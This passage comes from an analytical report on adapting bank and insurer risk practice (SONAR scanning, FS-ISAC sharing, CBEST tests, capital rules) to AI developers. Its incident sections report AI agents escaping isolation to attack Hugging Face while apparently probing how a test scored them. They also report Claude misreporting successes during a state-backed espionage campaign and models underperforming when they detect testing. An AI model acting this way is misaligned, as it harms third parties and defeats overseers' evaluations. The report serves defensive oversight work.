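| SONAR, 2015 | "Rising pandemic risk" was a theme |
| SONAR, 2017 | Underestimated infectious diseases, further away in time |
| SONAR, May 2019 | No pandemic theme among the 15; the nearest concerned vaccination |
| Allianz, January 2020 | 17th |
| World Economic Forum, January 2020 | 10th by impact, outside the top ten by likelihood |

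A year later, Allianz's respondents placed pandemics second and the Forum's placed infectious diseases first by impact. The polls had followed events.

Swiss Re has a better claim to have seen the danger, and its *Emerging risks and trends in the wake of coronavirus* cites the 2013 entry. That entry warned of sudden rises in deaths, but its recent examples were the mosquito-borne diseases dengue and West Nile fever, and its time frame ended four years before Covid-19 arrived. According to Insurance Journal (2017), the 2017 report placed the risk among those further off. The lack of a pandemic theme in *SONAR* (2019) is easier to defend, because SONAR features new or changing risks and Swiss Re already had a model for pandemic influenza. Still, a reader who took the 2019 report for a complete list would have missed the largest shock of the following year, although the report warns that it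 does not cover every risk.

A low rank can also be a reasonable answer to the question asked. If a severe pandemic happens about once in 50 years, the chance of one is 2% in any given year and about 18% over ten years. A risk manager naming three concerns for the next twelve months would sensibly choose other risks. Ranking risks by concern for the coming year therefore puts rare disasters low on the list, however much preparation they deserve.

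SONAR's other early ratings have a mixed record. The 2013 report rated runaway inflation and surging bond yields as high impact within one to three years, but they didn't arrive until 2021 and 2022. It rated robots and artificial intelligence as low impact and more than ten years away, but by 2023 SONAR was rating the hacking of AI systems as high impact. It also rated mobile-phone radiation and nanotechnology as high impact after more than ten years, a time frame that no later evidence could prove wrong because it has no end.

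Ratings without probabilities are hard to score, so the closest evidence on accuracy comes from other kinds of forecasts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics and found that they did little better than chance. Forecasts of new technology can be much further off. According to the drone entry, the US aviation regulator expected in 2013 that about 7,500 small drones would be in American airspace within five years. By 2023, about 361,000 commercial operators had registered. The difference in periods is too small to explain the gap.

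Insurers reply that they scan to prepare and do not claim to predict. The 2013 report says it is not a forecast and that some of its topics may never materialise. Patrick Raaflaub, Swiss Re's chief risk officer, told Insurance Day that SONAR was "a conversation starter". This is a fair defence against critics who count wrong time frames. It also means that scanning should be judged by what insurers changed before the losses came.

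By that test, insurers' scanning partly failed in the pandemic, because they foresaw the disease better than how it would cost them money. Martin Weymann, who led Swiss Re's work on emerging risks, said in 2020 that the industry had described the pandemic itself quite accurately, but that the strength of governments' reactions was new. Businesses closed by lockdowns claimed on policies that weren't written with a national shutdown in mind. In the UK, the dispute reached the Supreme Court, which ruled largely in favour of the policyholders in January 2021.

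### A scanning process for an AI developer

AI developers seem to have few processes like these, since Stelling and colleagues gave them low scores for finding unidentified risks. The process proposed here borrows SONAR's open submission and adds the deadlines that made the Lloyd's rule work. Its numbers are illustrative.

Any employee can submit a signal, including sales and customer support staff, who see how people use the models. Outside researchers and customers can too. Employees need a way to submit anonymously, because a signal may threaten a product their manager wants to sell. Each submission describes a possible harm, the steps that would lead to it and the evidence so far.

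Two or three specialists read and group new signals every week, and a wider panel from safety, security, policy and product reviews the list every month. A yearly cycle like that of Swiss Re's publication would be too slow, given how quickly open-weight models catch up. A signal that suggests serious harm is already under way goes straight to the officer responsible for the safety framework.

**What moves an item to a measured indicator.** The panel promotes an item when it meets three conditions:

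- It has a plausible route to severe harm that existing tests do not cover.
- The evidence includes two independent observations or one demonstration that others can repeat.
- Somebody can count something relevant at least once a month.

Some dangerous items will fail the last condition. The panel should turn those into scenarios, as a bank does in a reverse stress test. Otherwise, they will stay on the list because nobody can measure them. After two quarters without a decision, the panel must promote an item, turn it into a scenario or close it with written reasons.

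Every promoted item gets a named owner who has the authority to change the product and must reply in writing within 30 days. The head of the affected product can argue for closing an item but cannot close it alone. The board sees every overdue reply and every high-impact item the panel has closed, and internal auditors check a sample of closures each year.

Suppose a support engineer notices in March that a customer has connected the company's model to automated laboratory equipment. A second engineer reports another case a week later. Existing tests check whether the model gives dangerous biological advice, but not what happens when it runs experiments itself. The panel promotes the item in April. The indicator is the number of accounts that send instructions to laboratory equipment without a person approving each step.

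There are 12 such accounts in May. If the number reaches 25, the owner must test the model on laboratory tasks within a month. If it reaches 100, the company requires human approval for every experiment until the tests are complete. The amber threshold is low because the company has never run such tests and does not know how long they will take.

Submitters and panel members should also attach a probability and a date to each item, which SONAR does not do. The company can then calculate a *Brier score*, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

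score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the panel gives a 20% chance that 100 accounts will run laboratory equipment this way by December, it scores 0.04 if they do not and 0.64 if they do. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. After a few dozen forecasts, the company would have some evidence about whose warnings deserve attention. It can score forecasts of events that might precede a catastrophe, such as the number of accounts reaching 100, without waiting for the catastrophe itself.

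The panel should not use the score to decide which items to investigate. A forecaster who gives every rare disaster a probability near zero will usually be right, and can earn a good score that way. Auditors should therefore also measure the share of serious incidents whose cause was already on the list and had led someone to change a product, a test or a safeguard before the harm occurred.

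## Tracking adversary activity in finance and at AI developers

Thieves and spies study their targets and change their methods when a defence works. A bank that shuts out a group of fraudsters may face the same people a month later using a different trick, so last year's losses are a poor guide to this year's. Financial firms therefore look for recent information outside their own records. They share reports with competitors and hire testers to imitate attackers who are active now, and their insurers watch claims from thousands of customers. AI developers publish reports on people who misuse their models, but the numbers in them are harder to interpret.

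### Sharing reports among banks

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is a non-profit organisation that dates from 1999. Its member firms elect its board and represent $100 trillion in assets in more than 75 countries. According to FS-ISAC's *Intelligence* page, member firms supply the raw reports, and analysts in its Global Intelligence Office edit them, add to them and pass them on.

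Suppose criminals call a bank's helpdesk, posing as employees who have lost their passwords. If the bank reports this the same day, other banks can tighten their own helpdesk checks before the criminals call them. The first bank gains nothing from that report, but it shares the information because it may be the one receiving the warning next time.

Banks would hesitate to share reports that could reach customers or journalists, so FS-ISAC's *Who we are* page puts confidentiality at the centre of its "trust model". Senders label each report with a colour under the Traffic Light Protocol. Red restricts a report to its direct recipients, amber to their organisations and clients who need to know, and green to the wider security community.

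Small banks rarely have their own analysts. In 2015, FS-ISAC agreed to let the Federal Reserve Banks offer its threat information, including a weekly summary for directors and executives, to more than 10,000 institutions (FS-ISAC, 2015). Similar centres serve other industries, such as electricity and health, and share information with one another.

These accounts come from FS-ISAC itself and do not show how many attacks its warnings prevented. A bank cannot use the number of reports as an indicator of crime, because it also rises when more firms join or members report more diligently. The reports are most useful for their detail about methods, which security teams can act on directly and testers can turn into scenarios.

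### A test built on a threat report

The Bank of England and the UK's other financial regulators have run such tests since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a regulator can ask for a test as part of normal supervision or after an incident, and a firm can volunteer. The regulators oversee the test, and the firm hires two accredited providers, one to study its likely attackers and one to imitate them.

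The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* sets out four phases, which an invented bank can illustrate.

*Initiation* takes about six weeks. The regulator chooses the services to test, in this case the bank's payments to other banks. The bank picks a small control group to manage the test and tells nobody else, because security staff who knew about it would be unusually alert.

*Threat intelligence* takes about ten weeks. The first provider studies what an attacker could learn about the bank from outside, and which attackers have recently targeted similar firms. It finds that a criminal group has been reaching banks through their software suppliers, and writes a scenario in which this group tries to alter payments. The scenario is fictional, but every step must resemble something that real attackers have done. The regulator reviews the scenario before the test starts.

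Penetration testing takes about 14 weeks, including planning and review. The testers attack the bank's live systems within limits agreed in advance, and the control group can stop them at any time. If they get stuck, the control group may give them a "leg-up", such as the access a supplier's employee would have, so that they can test the defences further in. For example, they might reach the payment system without anyone noticing for nine days.

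*Closure* takes about four weeks. The bank writes a remediation plan, which might restrict what suppliers can reach and add an alarm for unusual access. The regulator comments on the plan and tracks it, usually for six to twelve months or longer. The nine days become a key control indicator (KCI), and the bank can set a target, such as one day, and test again.

CBEST has no pass mark, which reduces a bank's temptation to cheat. Some temptation remains, so the providers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank excluded a vulnerable system, warned its security staff about the test or pressed for a more positive report.

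### What the tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, published in January 2026 (A&O Shearman, *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report*, 2026), summarises 13 tests, in which the testers' tactics succeeded 469 times. The testers most often imitated state-backed groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders, but the weaknesses they exploited were mostly basic. Some firms had not installed software updates, some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks did not check who was calling.

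The firms also rated their own use of threat intelligence, on average scoring themselves above their targets. They gave themselves the highest marks for collecting and analysing intelligence and the lowest for planning what they needed it for. The Bank of England warns that a firm in this position may produce intelligence that does not match its needs. Even if a firm correctly identifies its likely attackers, they could still breach it through a basic weakness such as an old password.

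The average of 36 successful tactics per test cannot serve as an indicator for the whole industry, because regulators choose which firms to test, each test has a different scope, and the 2025 report was the first to map tactics in this way. The tests are more useful for identifying which safeguards fail repeatedly.

### The European rules

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes a similar method for the European Union, which national authorities may choose whether to adopt. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) made such tests compulsory for the financial firms that authorities select. According to the text reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, these firms must test their live systems at least once every three years, though an authority can ask a firm to test more or less often.

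The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details and follows TIBER-EU closely. The ECB oversees the tests for the largest euro area banks. It adopted TIBER-EU for them in November 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*.

| | CBEST | DORA tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Firms that the regulator asks | Firms that authorities identify under the law |
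| Frequency | Supervisors decide | At least every three years, unless the authority changes it |
| Gathering intelligence | About 10 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Attack | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks of active testing |
| Afterwards | Remediation plan that the regulator tracks | Remediation plan, and a joint replay by the attackers and defenders |

In the replay, the testers and the bank's security team go through the attack step by step so the defenders learn what they missed and when. The rules also require firms to use an outside intelligence provider, even when they use their own staff as testers.

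Both schemes have limits. Real attackers can spend many months preparing and do not have to obey the law, while testers have a few months and must avoid causing damage. The scenarios cover attacks that are probable on current evidence, so they may miss new methods. Test results also go out of date during the three years between tests, so banks need the shared reports in the meantime.

### From claims to prices and conditions

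Cyber insurers have something that neither a single bank nor a threat report can provide, which is a count of successful attacks among a known number of firms. They start with the expected-loss calculation that lenders use for cards:

premium = claim frequency × average cost of a claim ÷ share of premiums meant to pay claims

Suppose an insurer covers 8,000 similar firms and 120 of them make a claim in a year, a frequency of 1.5%. The average claim costs $120,000, and the insurer plans to spend 60% of its premiums on claims. Each firm's premium is 0.015 × $120,000 ÷ 0.6 = $3,000.

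The insurer then looks at who made the claims. One customer in eight had an outdated remote-access device that anyone could find on the internet. Those 1,000 firms made 50 claims, a frequency of 5%, while the other 7,000 made 70, or 1%. Priced separately, the two groups would pay premiums of $10,000 and $2,000. The insurer can charge the higher price, or it can make replacing the device a condition of the $2,000 policy. Most customers would replace it, so the claims data would have changed what firms do. Coalition, a US cyber insurer, reported a similar difference in 2024. Its customers with one common type of firewall device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim.

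Cyber insurance prices can rise quickly when attackers become more successful. After a surge in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, US prices for cyber cover rose by 130% in the year to the last quarter of 2021, according to the broker Marsh. Insurers also reduced the amounts they would pay for ransomware attacks and began to require safeguards such as a second login step. Prices later fell as losses fell and more insurers competed, so they reflect competition as well as danger.

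Claims records also miss some attacks. If an insurer doubles its deductible, small claims disappear from its records although the attacks continue. Insurers also exclude some attackers on purpose. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks. The policies must explain how the insurer and the customer will settle who was responsible, because a payment of millions may depend on it.

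### What AI developers report

A developer that sells access to its models can see how adversaries use them, unless the adversaries switch to an open-weight model running elsewhere. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on what they find.

| Developer | Publication | What it counts or describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Threat report, October 2025 | Networks of accounts that broke its rules: more than 40 disrupted since February 2024 |
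| OpenAI | Threat report, February 2026 | Case studies, including scams and covert influence campaigns |
| Anthropic | Threat report, August 2025 | Case studies, including one criminal who used Claude in extorting at least 17 organisations |
| Google | Report on misuse of Gemini, January 2025 | State-backed groups by country and purpose, from more than 20 countries |
| Google | Threat report, February 2026 | Case studies, including attempts to copy Gemini from its answers |

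The developers use different units. OpenAI counts networks, Google counts groups by the country behind them, and Anthropic mostly describes individual cases. The choice of unit can change a figure enormously. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which is three adversaries if counted by company and about 24,000 if counted by account. The developers' totals can't be added together, and none of them reports how many adversaries it failed to catch.

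In the best-known case, Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had disrupted an espionage campaign two months earlier. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-backed group that it calls GTG-1002. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic reported that the group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a small number. It estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

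Claude also claimed successes it had not achieved, so the attackers had to check its results. Outside researchers could not verify much of the account, because Anthropic held the records and published few of the technical traces that defenders usually share. The campaign is good evidence that a capable group will build a commercial model into its operations, but weaker evidence of how common this is, since it is a single case reported by the company that found it.

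In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) when some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

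A threat report would have given Hugging Face little help, because it would have profiled criminals and states, and this attack involved no hostile customer to ban. The company with the most useful records did not connect them to the attack until four days after Hugging Face announced it. AI developers and their suppliers should therefore list other developers' agents among their possible attackers, and keep a named contact at each company who can check its logs within hours.

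### Why a count of bans can mislead

Many developers would use the number of accounts they ban as a key risk indicator (KRI). The trouble is that it depends on the developer's skill as well as the adversaries' activity:

number of bans = number of adversaries × detection rate

A developer may ban more accounts because its detection improved, even if the threat has not grown. Suppose it bans 20 accounts linked to serious criminals in one year and 40 in the next, after new monitoring software raised its detection rate from 10% to 20%. The true number of such accounts was 200 in both years (20 ÷ 0.10 and 40 ÷ 0.20).

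The opposite error, missing a real increase in adversaries, is more dangerous. If adversaries learn to hide and the detection rate falls from 10% to 5%, a steady 20 bans means their number has doubled from 200 to 400. A developer that does not know its detection rate cannot tell these cases apart, but it has several ways to estimate the rate or work without it.

**Fixed detection rules.** The developer keeps last year's monitoring rules running alongside the new ones and counts what each set would have caught. If the old rules find 20 accounts in both years and the new ones find 40, the increase from 20 to 40 came from better detection. Adversaries will gradually learn to avoid the old rules, so the developer should replace them from time to time, running the outgoing and replacement rules together for a few months to link the two series of counts.

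**Audited samples.** Reviewers examine accounts chosen at random, including those that no rule has flagged. Because serious adversaries are rare, finding even a few takes many reviews. If there are 200 among a million accounts, a random sample of 10,000 would contain two on average, and about one such sample in seven would contain none. Sampling from accounts more likely to belong to adversaries is more efficient. Suppose a broad filter picks out 20,000 unusual accounts, and reviewers find 15 adversaries in a random 2,000 of them. That suggests about 150 among the 20,000, with a plausible range of roughly 80 to 250. This estimate leaves out adversaries whose accounts look ordinary.

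**Planted tests.** In a more direct method modeled on CBEST, the developer's testers could open 50 accounts and imitate methods from recent threat reports without telling the monitoring team. If the team catches 10, the detection rate is about 20%, so 40 bans of real adversaries would imply about 200 in total. With only 50 tests, the rate could be anywhere from 11% to 33%, which puts the true number between about 120 and 360. The tests also cover only the methods the testers know about.

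**Pooled counts.** Two developers can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many criminal groups use their models. Suppose one has caught 40 groups, the other has caught 30, and six groups are on both lists. The second developer has caught six of the first one's 40, or 15%. If it catches 15% of all groups, the total is 30 ÷ 0.15 = 200. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that all the groups use both companies' models and that getting caught by one company does not make a group more likely to get caught by the other. Careless groups probably get caught by both, so the true total is likely to be higher.

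A developer could combine these estimates and publish a range instead of a count. A threshold should depend on the range. If last year's estimate was 120 to 360 and this year's is 150 to 400, the developer has no good evidence of change, even if it has banned many more accounts.

### Why waiting for harm is too late

An indicator of activity also needs a rule for single events serious enough to report at once. Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and tested them on ten incidents, most of them real and documented. Under these criteria, five incidents fell into the top category, *escalate*, and two into *alert*, which calls for sharing information or other support. The other three were discarded.

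One criterion requires escalation, even if no one has confirmed harm, when a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of its system. Gomez and colleagues took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox immediately.

AI law mostly works differently. On one reading, almost every kind of serious incident under the EU's AI Act requires harm to have occurred. California's SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The developer may know about the theft within a day, but the harm would happen months later on somebody else's computers, where the developer may never see it. By the time anyone could prove that the theft caused the harm, it would be too late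 to limit the damage.

Espionage raises the same difficulty. A campaign like GTG-1002 may injure nobody and destroy nothing, and a victim may not know what the spies took. That campaign met the criteria for immediate escalation. The Hugging Face intrusion happened after Gomez and colleagues finished their assessment, but a rule covering loss of control would presumably have applied to it on the first day.

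Small incidents can also add up. According to Anthropic, GTG-1002 split its work into requests that each looked innocent. Another of the eight criteria therefore calls for assessing together any incidents that share a cause and occur within a set period. DORA already requires banks to do this with related computer failures. SB 53 has no such provision, and part of its definition requires a single incident to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

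Gomez and colleagues recommend handling problems that never stop the way banks handle fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and investigates when losses exceed a set tolerance. A developer could treat attempted misuse the same way, once it has a baseline that does not change whenever its detection improves.

Gomez and colleagues wrote the study's criteria and also judged the results, and different assessors might have reached different answers. Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often the criteria would miss something, and all ten were already well known, so the test gives little indication of how many false alarms a developer would face. In one incident, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria discarded this incident because AI had not caused the attack,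 yet an early report might have mattered more there than in any of the other nine.

### Sharing between AI developers

AI developers have started to build something like FS-ISAC. In a report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, mentions forums where developers voluntarily disclose problems to one another, workshops, and partnerships with outside experts. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information-sharing centre for AI, modelled on those in other industries.

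These channels have limited reach. The Forum's report lists only six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), while FS-ISAC reaches thousands of institutions. The Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models are not members. A warning shared among the six would not reach a smaller company that a banned group might try next.

Members also have reasons not to share information. Details of an attack can reveal a weakness in a company's product or private information about its customers, and competition law makes lawyers wary of meetings between rivals. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be compulsory because developers see most of the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it. A bank has an incentive to warn others because criminals steal from banks directly. When criminals misuse an AI model, the victims are usually outsiders,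 and the developer's main loss is to its reputation, which a report may damage further.

Common definitions would help even without new laws. If one company reports networks and another reports accounts, people using a shared database cannot tell that both have met the same group. The members could agree on a reporting unit, a short list of categories and a deadline, such as 24 hours for a suspected state-backed group. A neutral office could then combine the reports without naming the companies that sent them.

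Even full cooperation would leave gaps. Gomez and colleagues describe a set of Russian influence campaigns that used AI to produce fake news. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors linked the campaigns to one another, using evidence that AI developers did not have. A sharing centre for AI would therefore need members from outside the industry, including people who study what happens to text, images and code after they leave the developers' systems.

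## Where the comparison between banks and AI developers fails

AI harms fall mostly on outsiders, which matters for capital requirements as well as for the sharing of threat reports. Many of the bank rules described so far ultimately require banks to hold capital, which absorbs a bank's own losses.

### Capital and harm to outsiders

Capital can absorb a bank's losses because both are sums of money. The hypothetical bank in the stress test lost $4.8 billion, and its shareholders' money covered the loss, so depositors lost nothing. If a developer's model helps someone release a pathogen, the money in the developer's account does not prevent or reverse the illness.

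*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) compares the rules that banks follow for their models with what AI agents would need. Much of the organisation carries over, such as a register of every agent and separate teams to build, check and audit them. A capital reserve doesn't carry over because the harms from AI agents are of several kinds that nobody can add into one total, and many are irreversible. The paper proposes containment instead, meaning limits on what an agent can reach.

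It also warns against relying on diversification. A bank that lends to 100 unrelated firms, each with a 1% chance of default, expects one default and can practically rule out all 100 defaulting. If a company runs 100 agents on the same model, and there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that makes every agent fail, the expected number of failures is still one, but all 100 would fail together.

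Bank capital protects outsiders to some extent. Supervisors require banks to hold more of it than shareholders would choose because a failing bank hurts depositors, borrowers and other banks. That reason for outside rules applies at least as strongly to AI developers, even if holding capital does not help.

Insurance might give AI developers a stronger financial reason to be careful. A firm is *judgment-proof* if it could cause more damage than it could pay for. A company worth $50 billion that might cause $500 billion of damage can lose at most $50 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers could partly make up for this by inspecting their customers, charging careless ones more and paying for safety research. Insurance also makes customers less careful, since somebody else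 will pay for the damage, and the insurer's efforts have to outweigh that effect.

Trout thinks they could in AI, but only if governments intervene. He favours compulsory insurance for catastrophes alone, from a specialised insurer, ideally one that a few major developers own together. He would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer that it owns and that covers no one else. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research. His proposal would change what developers do before a disaster. Afterwards, the insurer could compensate some victims, but only those who could prove which model had harmed them.

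Banks also have a lender of last resort. When depositors panic, a central bank can lend to banks that are sound but short of cash, as the Federal Reserve did after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Mehta points out that nobody could do the equivalent once a dangerous AI system had spread. His nearest substitute is an emergency shutdown plan, modelled on the "living wills" in which large banks explain how they could be closed in an orderly way. Such a plan could work for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for weights that someone has stolen or published. An AI developer therefore has to put far more of its effort into prevention and helping defenders prepare than a bank with the same tolerance for risk would.

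### Developers move their own indicators

Unlike the card lender, a leading AI developer can change the external indicators it watches, because its releases set the frontier from which analysts measure the open-weight lag. Rivals also read its published research, and some may train on its models' answers. If the lag shortens, the developer's own decisions may be part of the cause.

Finance has the same problem, although usually because many firms act together. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, distinguish shocks from outside a system from those that the system generates or amplifies itself. Their first example is London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently when crowds walked across it on its opening day in June 2000. Engineers could reasonably expect the slight sideways pushes from thousands of people's steps to be random and cancel out, but when the bridge moved,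 everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which moved it further. Later tests found that the swaying increased only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then rose sharply when ten more joined.

Markets can behave the same way, and a single successful firm can start the process. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, bought riskier bonds and bet against similar safer ones, expecting the prices to converge. Its profits attracted imitators, whose trades reduced the profit on each bet, so the fund and its imitators borrowed more to compensate. In July 1998 the investment bank Salomon Brothers closed its desk for such trades. As traders sold their positions, prices moved against everyone who held similar ones, and lenders demanded more collateral, which forced further sales. Danielsson and Shin compare ordinary risk models to roulette, where a gambler's bets do not affect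 the wheel, and argue that a crisis is more like poker, where each player's bets affect what the others do.

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, state the idea formally. People act on the risk they perceive, their actions change the actual risk, and the system settles where the two agree. The same reasoning applies to competing AI developers. Suppose developers A and B each test a new model for 12 weeks. B cuts two weeks for reasons of its own, and each developer also cuts 0.9 weeks for every week the other cuts:

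A's cut = 0.9 × B's cut

B's cut = 2 + 0.9 × A's cut

If A's risk team treats B's two-week cut as fixed, it expects A to cut 1.8 weeks and still test for about ten. But A and B each respond to the other's cuts, and both equations hold only when A has cut about 9.5 weeks and B about 10.5, leaving A two and a half weeks of testing and B one and a half. If each developer matched only half of the other's cuts, A would cut 1.3 weeks and B 2.7. The result depends mostly on how strongly the two respond to each other, which a scenario with fixed outside conditions omits.

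A developer can still use external indicators, but its scenarios must include its competitors' reactions, and it should estimate how much of any change in an indicator it caused. It can also use its influence over the indicator by withholding technical details, delaying a release or closing accounts that rivals use to copy its model.

### Few losses and nothing to audit

Besides keeping records of past defaults, a bank must keep books in which assets equal debts plus shareholders' equity. If it hides a bad loan, it has to list an asset that brings in no cash, and an auditor can check for that cash.

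Mehta observes that AI capability has no such accounting identity. A model's test score can rise because someone wrote better instructions or gave it better tools, even though the model hasn't changed. Some models have also performed worse when they detected that they were being tested, which a loan cannot do. No market continuously reprices the danger a developer poses to others. Lenders to Russia could watch the cost of default insurance jump in 2022, but a developer's share price mainly reflects what its shareholders expect to earn.

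A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose developers have released capable models for three years without a disaster, and the yearly probability of one has been constant. Even if that probability were 63%, there would still be a 5% chance of three years without a disaster. To show with the usual 95% confidence that it was below 1%, developers would need about 300 years without a disaster. They would also have to assume that the risk stayed the same while the models improved.

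Banks also lack centuries of data on their worst losses. The Basel Committee abandoned the advanced approach to operational risk, which required banks to estimate their losses in the worst year in a thousand. *Finalising Basel III* (2017) also acknowledges that banks cannot reliably model loans that rarely default. It stopped banks from using their most flexible models for lending to other banks and to companies with revenues above €500 million, and it ended internal modelling of shareholdings. Banks must now rely more on figures that supervisors set, which are cruder but harder to manipulate.

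An AI developer should therefore copy how banks now treat risks they cannot measure well, rather than how they treat credit cards. It should use probabilities as rough ranges and base its limits on what it can observe, such as the share of planted attacks that its monitoring catches. Mehta's practice of using the top of the plausible range when a developer discloses too little is a reasonable version of this, and it gives the developer a reason to produce better evidence.

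### Annual reviews and monthly changes

Credit booms build over years, but Mehta estimates that the equivalent cycles in AI last from weeks to a few quarters, which leaves supervisors little time to exercise judgement.

The Federal Reserve's normal stress-test timetable would be too slow for AI. The Fed tests banks using their accounts from the end of December, publishes the results in June and applies new requirements in October. An AI regulator on the same timetable would test the best closed model available in December and require tighter safeguards in October. If open-weight models were four months behind closed ones, anyone could have downloaded an equally capable model since April.

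Finance also has faster procedures, such as the immediate release of a buffer or the OECD's extraordinary review of Russia. Mehta's danger thresholds would work the same way.

Fast automatic rules have a poor reputation in finance because of the stock market crash of October 1987. Many funds followed programmes for selling shares as prices fell. According to Danielsson and Shin, the programmes called for about $12 billion of sales between 14 and 16 October, but the funds sold only about $4 billion. The remaining sales were still pending when the market opened on Monday 19 October, and contributed to the crash.

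That example is less worrying for AI than it looks. When every fund sells at once, prices fall further and the funds lose more. If every developer tightened its safeguards at once, customers would face delays, but the models would not become more dangerous. The main drawback of a fast trigger in AI is false alarms, because a signal measured over two weeks is noisier than one measured over two years. This problem grows with the number of triggers.

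Annual review still suits matters that change slowly, such as who reports to the board, but each assessment of a model's capabilities needs an expiry date. If the lag is four months, for example, an assessment might lapse after two, or as soon as the model gains new tools. The developer would then have to restrict the model or test it again.

### Releasing a buffer and relaxing a safeguard

Supervisors relax some rules in a crisis because enforcing them would make things worse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, UK regulators suspended a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. Danielsson and Shin report that the suspension lasted several weeks, and that regulators weakened the test again in 2002 to keep insurers from dumping shares. Supervisors release capital buffers for the same reason, letting banks cover losses with capital they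 already hold.

Unlike a bank's capital buffer, a safeguard on an AI model does not store anything the developer can use later. If a developer relaxes its filters when an equally capable open-weight model appears, it removes protection just as more people gain access to the dangerous capability. The clauses in safety frameworks that allow this work in the opposite direction from a bank's buffer release, though the two can look similar.

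Suppose 100 people want to misuse a closed model and its safeguards stop 90 of them. Then an open-weight model of equal ability appears. The argument for relaxing the closed model's safeguards is that they no longer prevent much, but this holds only if most attackers would switch to the open-weight model.

| Share of the 90 who switch | People who get help with safeguards in place | People who get help without them | People the safeguards still stop |
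|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 70% | 73 | 100 | 27 |
| 95% | About 96 | 100 | About 4 |

If 95% of the people who would misuse the model switch to another one, a filter that also turns away thousands of security researchers is hard to justify. If 70% switch, the filter still stops more than a quarter of them. The share who switch is probably higher among organised groups than among lone amateurs who have never rented a server.

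The table also assumes that the two models are equally useful, which Hacktron's test gives some reason to doubt. Once some developers relax their filters, others can cite that as a reason to relax theirs, as in the example of the shrinking test periods.

Safeguards lose their value at different rates. Refusals may stop few people once an alternative exists, but the developer can still learn from monitoring who is attempting an attack and which methods they use. A developer could therefore relax some refusals while keeping its monitoring and protection against theft.

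A developer could also relax restrictions only for defenders, such as hospitals' security contractors and the maintainers of widely used software, who need powerful tools most when attackers have just acquired them. This would resemble the release of a capital buffer more closely than relaxing the rules for everyone, because it would help to limit the damage. The developer would have to approve these users in advance, since checking thousands of applicants during an emergency would take too long.

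### Who checks the firm's own reading

A bank that estimates its own risks has an incentive to underestimate them, because lower estimates reduce the capital it must hold. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) tested whether banks act on this incentive, using records of individual loans from the period when Germany introduced capital rules based on banks' internal models. The banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new rules defaulted more often, yet banks held less capital against them.

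Honest error could explain some of this, but the banks charged higher interest on the same loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier. In a later version of *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) found that the banks that gained more from underreporting did more of it.

The Basel Committee responded with an *output floor*. A bank may still use its own models, but the total risk-weighted assets they produce cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure from the supervisors' standard method. Suppose the standard method gives a bank $200 billion and its own models give $120 billion. The floor is 0.725 × $200 billion = $145 billion, so with a requirement of 7.5%, the bank must hold about $10.9 billion of capital instead of $9 billion.

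The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the floor was in effect in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions. US regulators, by contrast, proposed in March 2026 to end the use of internal models for credit and operational risk but keep them, without the floor, for market risk, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*.

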